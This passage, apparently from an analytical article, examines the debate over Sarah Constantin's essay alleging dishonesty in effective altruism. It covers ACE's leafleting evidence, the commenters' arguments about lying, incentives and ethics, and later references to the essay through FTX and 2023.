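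ACE's defenders had a good argument against the charge of deliberate deception. ACE would have had little reason to exaggerate the evidence for leafleting on an obscure page to benefit charities it had declined to recommend most highly. None of its top charities focused mainly on leafleting, and it had cited its doubts about leafleting as a reason for not giving Vegan Outreach its top recommendation. One commenter guessed that 100 times as many people saw the list of top charities as saw the leafleting page.

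Even so, the exaggeration may have done harm. ACE still listed Vegan Outreach as a "standout" charity, and until November 2016 its review opened by calling leafleting one of the most effective ways to help animals. Vegan Outreach was one of ACE's two top charities at the time of the 2013 study.

On 24 January, Carl Shulman suggested that organisations could check whether a page was misleading by paying people online to read it and answer questions about the points where it might mislead them. This avoids relying on staff, who already know the caveats and may not notice how easy they are to miss. ACE, for example, could have shown some readers the old page and others the version with the disclaimer, then asked both groups how likely it was that leaflets reduced meat eating. If the second group's answers were no closer to the researchers' own, the disclaimer wasn't working. Giving What We Can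 could have tested the pledge the same way, by asking readers what someone who had signed it should do after a pay cut.

### No evidence, or evidence of no effect?

Some critics thought even ACE's disclaimers were too kind to leafleting, because they mentioned a lack of evidence but not the evidence that leaflets had no effect. The board member replied that the studies were consistent with a positive effect, a negative one or none. Nathan said that ACE's own study had "found no effect". ACE called this misleading because the study had found significant effects for red meat and poultry. Nathan's summary ignored those results, but ACE left out that they came from the comparison that wasn't randomised.

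The board member was right about how little such small studies can show. If leaflets turned 1% of readers vegetarian, a group of 123 readers would still contain no converts about 29% of the time, so finding none would be only weak evidence that leaflets don't work. Later that year, ACE assembled a larger body of evidence, which could show more.

Greig's *Leafleting Intervention Report* (2017) pooled six randomised trials for Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), including the 2013 study. All six had serious risks of bias. ACE's *Summary of RCF Trials Particularly Relevant to Farmed Animal Advocacy Leafleting* (2017) describes a trial at a music tour that began with 3,233 people and had 577 left three months later. For every type of food, the pooled results were compatible with no effect, though most estimates leaned slightly towards an increase in consumption. The interval for red meat ran from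 roughly a 3% decrease to a 14% increase.

These results count against large benefits but can't exclude small ones. If 1% of readers gave up red meat, average consumption would fall by about 1%, which is well inside the interval. The pooled trials therefore removed most of the reason for believing the conversion rate in the 2014 report, though they did not disprove it. Animal Charity Evaluators (2017) concluded that leafleting was probably less effective than some other ways of helping farmed animals, and its new estimate of the effect of a dollar ranged from three fewer farmed animals to ten more. The old report is now marked as archived and links to the new one. Even *Concerns with ACE research*, a later critique of the organisation, called the 2017 report good and a major improvement on its predecessor.

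Researchers have not found a much better message since. Green, Smith and Mathur (2024), in *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, reviewed the most rigorous trials and concluded that no persuasive message was well validated as a way to reduce overall consumption of animal products. Red and processed meat seemed easier to cut, but the researchers warned that cutting them could be bad for animals if people ate more chicken and fish instead. In the 2012 survey behind ACE's original estimate, twice as many students had given up red meat as had given up chicken.

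## Did the cases show a wider problem?

Constantin's evidence came from four people and two organisations, but in her title she accused a whole movement. To justify that, she had to name accurately what they had done and give some reason to think it was common, and she had trouble with both.

### Was it lying?

Constantin gave up the word "lying" within five days. In her follow-up she called the title inflammatory and, worse in her view, not quite accurate, because none of the remarks she had quoted was a lie. She wrote that most of them defended dishonest behaviour and that Todd's had seemed to her to show a bias against open debate. She thought "dishonesty" would have been a better word. She apologised for exaggerating, admitted she had not taken care to avoid discrediting "a vast swath of innocents", and said she wanted more people to read her accusatory posts before she published them.

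Hoffman had already tried to separate Constantin's charge from its title. Her quotations could be read as showing that the speakers lied, or as evidence of norms that make deception easier. He thought the first reading was often doubtful and the second often right. Wiblin, for example, gave his opinion of the pledge openly, so he wasn't lying. But if the pledge was as easy to leave as Constantin took him to mean, and the public saw only a rising count of lifelong promises, people could form a false belief that nobody had stated.

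The second reading is easier to support but also easier to abuse, because a suspicious enough reader might take any remark in favour of tact or brevity as condoning deception. Hoffman wouldn't say in his post whether the examples amounted to "a lying problem". In the comments he agreed that the word was wrong and wished that Constantin had written "dishonesty problem". He said that many people would still have objected, but that they would have been mistaken.

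Constantin's own honesty was also questioned, because she had claimed in the comments under her essay that she had exaggerated on purpose. Gregory Lewis, apparently the writer of the long comment under Raemon's post, quoted her as wanting to "inflame people against EA" and thought this hypocritical in someone who objected to exploitative communication. He wrote that uncharitable reading, deliberate strategy and hypocrisy were each regrettable, and together "contemptible".

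Constantin then retracted the claim. She wrote that it had been an emotional outburst, that she did not endorse dishonesty for a good cause, and that giving in to that temptation had always backfired on her. She seems to have withdrawn only the attitude, because she still said that she had exaggerated for effect. Lewis added a note about the retraction to his comment.

In 2022 a reader brought the episode up again as a reason not to read the essay. Another reader, Linch, replied under Young's post that people shouldn't expect their critics to be saints and were too quick to treat hypocrisy as decisive in an intellectual disagreement. Linch's point holds for Constantin's arguments and for the leafleting figures, which were weak whoever pointed it out. But readers had relied on Constantin to tell them what Todd and Wiblin meant, and someone who exaggerates for effect is less reliable on that.

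Raemon thought that a provocative title with a hazy definition of lying might have been the only way to force the conversation, much as someone might overstate global warming fourfold to make the public care. He still didn't think a healthy intellectual community would work that way. In the comments under Hoffman's post, he said he had once worked at an organisation that couldn't publish foundations' reviews of the charities they endorsed, even favourable ones, because the foundations feared scrutiny. He thought such foundations would give up on being more open if they saw people describe remarks like Todd's as lying. On the other hand, critics had complained about the leafleting page for years, and ACE added its disclaimer within two days of Constantin's essay.

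### Unusually bad examples

Constantin and a few friends had noticed these remarks and thought them unusually bad; she had not surveyed the movement. She argued that this was a fair way to raise a suspicion, just as it is reasonable to suggest that a presidential administration has a racism problem if a few people in it have made racist remarks.

Quoting a few bad remarks can fairly raise a suspicion of a wider problem, but it doesn't show how common such remarks are. Suppose members of a movement make 10,000 public remarks in a year. If one in a thousand is bad, a critic has 10 to choose from, and if one in twenty is bad, the critic has 500. An essay that quotes five will look the same in either case.

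Senior officials set the tone of an administration, and Todd ran one of the movement's main organisations, which strengthens her analogy. But the remarks were casual, and casual remarks may be more candid than polished ones but are also more likely to misstate the speaker's view. Wiblin said that he had written his comments in a minute or two each, for what he thought was a handful of readers, and that someone should have spoken to him before building broad claims on them. MacAskill said he rarely posted on Facebook because people had quoted his comments there as his settled view.

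Lewis drew the opposite conclusion from the same cases. People had challenged every one of Constantin's examples at the time, often from inside the movement, and he thought organisations usually admitted their mistakes and changed. He added two examples, one about the promotion of the movement's conferences and the other about a misused statistic from the Stern report on climate change. He thought effective altruism was more honest than almost any other group he could think of.

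He had no data for the comparison, and the leafleting page is an awkward example of self-correction because the correction took so long. Doing better than other groups isn't a full answer either. In Raemon's summary, Constantin thought the movement had to hold itself to a higher standard than usual to succeed where others had failed.

By contrast, a Berkeley commenter called Fluttershy said they had stopped identifying as an effective altruist after meeting too many dishonest and uncooperative people who called themselves one, more often in person than online. Friends had laughed at Fluttershy as an "Effective Kantian" for being the only one unwilling to do something illegal. Committed members had spoken approvingly of people who manipulated outsiders for their own gain, reasoning that the manipulators might later donate more. Fluttershy had also met plenty of admirable people, but was too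 afraid of the social consequences to give examples that might identify anyone. A reader in Berlin had seen nothing like this. When he once asked about illegal or uncooperative ways of doing good, other members promptly told him such methods were short-sighted.

Neither account can be generalised, but Fluttershy's shows a gap in Constantin's method, because she could quote only what people were willing to write in public. She could easily find someone who openly wondered whether a lie might be justified, but would have nothing to quote from someone who quietly misled donors. Hoffman had a similar worry, writing that public discussion may get worse if people punish the admission of a dishonest policy but not the dishonesty.

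One commenter thought Constantin had made a weak case outside animal advocacy, but that the people who answered her on Facebook by defending deliberate lying had "basically" confirmed it. Constantin made the same point in her follow-up. Another commenter found such remarks "pedantic at best and edgy at worst" and said most of the effective altruists he worked with tried to be honest even when there were apparent reasons not to be. The replies are also a skewed sample, because an essay about lying will attract people who enjoy defending lying in the abstract.

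Lewis suggested that an independent group could collect criticisms anonymously and investigate the most common ones. That would help with fear of retaliation, but the criticisms still wouldn't be a representative sample. A random sample of public claims would help with both problems. If someone randomly drew 100 claims from the organisations' websites, checked each against what the staff believed, and found none misleading, the true rate of misleading claims would probably be below about 3%, because at 3% the chance of finding none is only about 5%.

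### What the movement rewarded

Vipul Naik, a commenter under Raemon's post, gave a reason to expect a wider problem without accusing anyone of bad character. Most of the movement's organisations measured success in people and money. Giving What We Can counted pledges, GiveWell counted the donations it had influenced, and 80,000 Hours counted changes of career plan. An organisation that became more careful with the truth would not raise any of these numbers much.

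Naik's main example was GiveWell. He guessed that it could have been much sloppier and still have moved about as much money, as long as its reviews looked well researched. He thought the reviews had improved very little from 2014 to 2015 and much more from 2015 to 2016, yet he expected donations to grow less in the second period, or even fall. He thought careful work was rewarded most when a few dozen donors gave hundreds of thousands of dollars each, because those donors had reason to check it.

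On this account, an organisation could drift towards an uncritical audience without anyone planning it. But Naik also thought it remarkable, to the movement's credit, that many organisations kept fairly high standards when their supporters demanded so little. He doubted that honesty is always rewarded in the long run. He thought the link between honesty and reward was probably stronger over a decade than over a year, but still far from perfect.

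Carl Shulman thought the connection was closer if one looked at total impact instead of growth, and suggested two remedies. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had begun to record predictions about their grants, and other organisations could build a track record by doing the same. Donors could also enter a lottery. If 100 people each put in $1,000 and one of them, drawn at random, decides where the whole $100,000 goes, each still directs $1,000 on average. But spending 20 hours on research makes sense for $100,000 and rarely for $1,000, so a good first impression is less likely to sway the winner.

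Some commenters disliked the focus on incentives. One, who had been in the Army, was surprised that people talked so much about organisations and never about leadership, and suggested hiring some sceptical outsiders so that staff would feel watched. Another pointed out that the largest charities didn't seem especially rigorous, so growth might not need rigour at all. That commenter thought lower standards of honesty would be very damaging if most of the movement's value came from new research, but would matter less if it came from moving money to charities already known to be good.

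### How many lives is respect worth?

Some of Constantin's critics thought she had avoided the real question. Holly Elmore, in a comment that Young reproduced, asked her to suppose that persuading "easy marks" to take the pledge did save more lives than persuading fewer people more gently. "How many lives is extra respect worth?" she asked. Elmore wrote that Constantin was treating the answer as obvious when it was an ethical position she had to defend.

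Constantin answered that giving to charity and respecting other people's consent were not on the same scale, because she considered giving a personal decision and respecting consent an obligation. As a virtue ethicist, she also distrusted any calculation that recommended a lie. She recognised that this answered Elmore only for someone who shared her values. Lewis was closer to Constantin in practice and put candour ahead of almost any immediate benefit, but he recommended Elmore's comment as a persuasive defence of giving candour less weight. He understood Elmore to be willing to relax the norms only occasionally and for substantial gains.

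Another commenter under Raemon's post defended upbeat promotion. He argued that nobody donates purely by weighing evidence, and that a charity that gave up impulse donations and cheerful fundraising parties would lose so much money that it would no longer be a good choice. He proposed that charities avoid falsehoods, present themselves in the best light, and publish full and truthful data for anyone who looked. He expected that careful donors would then abandon bad charities, which would shrink or reform, and that casual donors' money would end up in better places. His rule covered only false statements, and he accepted ("so be it") that a charity might have to imply that it was highly effective in order to reduce suffering.

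ACE's leafleting page had been close to this arrangement, with an encouraging sentence at the top and the weaknesses further down, but it didn't work as he predicted. The Slate Star Codex post on offsetting used the figures, though its readers were not casual donors. The plan also requires careful donors to notice problems and withdraw their money, which Naik doubted they would do.

Even on Elmore's terms, one can object that her calculation leaves out most of the cost. One commenter thought the main question was whether strategic dishonesty would put off future donors as large as Good Ventures, the foundation that funded much of Open Philanthropy's giving. Suppose a misleading campaign raises an extra $1 million but has a 1% chance of losing a donor who would have given $1 billion. The expected loss is $10 million, far more than the campaign raises. If the chance is 0.01%, the expected loss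 is $100,000 and the campaign pays. Nobody can estimate such a chance well, and the commenter suspected that people would lean towards dishonesty because its benefits were easier to count.

This is why several people preferred a rule. The discussion included an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a traveller stranded in the desert offers a driver a reward for taking him home. Once he is home, the traveller will gain nothing by paying. If the driver can tell that he won't pay, the driver will leave him there, so the traveller would have done better to be someone who keeps promises. The example supports honesty when other people can judge a person's character, but it gives less support for honesty on a charity's website, because most readers can't judge the people behind it.

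The commenter JBeshir made an argument against lying that applies even if the liar is never caught. He said that people run on "corrupted hardware", a phrase borrowed from the rationalist writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, so their judgement is untrustworthy when they are deciding whether a good end justifies a bad means. Someone who cares only about consequences should therefore refuse to reason that way. In practice this is very close to Constantin's advice to trust the general rule over one's own estimate, and it requires no virtue ethics. Even if the argument is right, lying may sometimes do more good, but people are bad at recognising when it would.

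Hoffman thought the trouble started earlier, with a person's belief that they are personally responsible for everything that happens. He noted that this can't be true of everyone at once, because it would count the same responsibility many times. Someone who believes it, he wrote, will feel entitled to manage other people for the greater good and will forget that those people might help if they knew the facts. A reader who sympathised with him wasn't sure how many effective altruists reasoned like this, and Hoffman's only evidence was his own impressions.

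### Later uses of the essay

LessWrong users were already using the essay as shorthand when they argued over criticism of Open Philanthropy and CEA in 2017. One participant complained that someone's claims about the two organisations looked much like an attempt to punish them and build public animosity. Another replied that Constantin had written about exactly this in her section on the idea that criticism harms the movement, and asked, "Have we learned nothing since then?" The first participant answered that they had never called all criticism harmful. The exchange repeated the original misunderstanding with Todd, and the person citing Constantin relied on the framing she had since withdrawn as an exaggeration.

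Young brought the essay back to the EA Forum in August 2022. He disliked its title but thought the essay was perhaps among the three best criticisms of effective altruism he had read, because it gave specific examples. His post also included a comparison with the campaign to leave the European Union, which had advertised the £350 million a week that Britain paid in without subtracting what it got back. This was meant to show how tempting such figures are to anyone who has to persuade a public with little interest in the details.

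The post's final score was minus three. A reader called Kaleem voted against it partly because the essay seemed badly out of date, since by 2022 the movement was offering significant rewards for good criticism. Linch somewhat agreed. The prizes are evidence against the complaint that leaders didn't want criticism, at least of the movement's ideas. They are weaker evidence about whether organisations described their own work candidly, which had been the problem with the leafleting page.

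Around the same time, Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation funded CEA, made a similar argument without citing Constantin. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022), he warned that a community devoted to doing as much good as possible, but unable to agree on what "good" meant, would always be tempted to cut corners. He thought that if 80% of its utilitarians believed their theory supported honesty and 20% didn't, the community would be unusually dishonest, and the minority might change the calculation for everyone else. Someone with five randomly chosen colleagues from such a group would have a 67% chance of working with at least one of the 20%.

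Karnofsky believed that effective altruists had unusually high integrity, but more despite utilitarianism than because of it. He doubted that any argument from consequences was convincing enough to keep everyone honest, and preferred to rely on moderation and ordinary decency. A commenter replied that members already faced more pressure towards moderation than away from it, since most people want to be liked and live normal lives.

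Two months later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Within days of the collapse, members writing about it on the forum linked to Karnofsky's essay. The case resembles what Constantin warned about, people gathering money and power first and promising to do good later. But it is one more conspicuous example, and a fraud against an exchange's customers is weak evidence about how candid the movement's charities were with their donors.

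In 2023 Elizabeth, the blogger who had tested prior review, returned to the wider charge with different evidence. Elizabeth argued that vegan advocates within effective altruism had spread falsehoods about nutrition and made honest discussion of it exhausting, mostly without intending to, and that some young converts had damaged their health as a result. Elizabeth cited ACE's slowness over leafleting as an older example. These cases, too, were hand-picked, as Elizabeth acknowledged.

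After Elizabeth left the movement, LessWrong users argued about what had gone wrong. One blamed a culture of kind people who would trade honesty for good publicity or more recruits, rather than "occasional bad people" like Bankman-Fried. This person thought students were going into careers they would have refused if anyone had been candid with them at the start. Another suspected that the worst recruiting was for AI safety. A third thought most of the difference between effective altruists and rationalists came from how their organisations worked and how money and information moved between them, and gave this about three times the weight of personal values. Naik had started much the same disagreement in 2017.

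A more recent EA Forum post discussed what to do when a calculation favours lying. The writer imagined a pandemic model whose results favour announcing a confirmed outbreak before the test results are in, and an AI safety advocate who privately expects advanced AI to take decades but talks about five years in public to get regulation passed. The post cited Constantin's essay for the warning that even a hint of "ends justify the means" thinking could corrupt the movement and take away its legitimacy. This is a fair use of her general arguments, which don't depend on whether she read Todd correctly.
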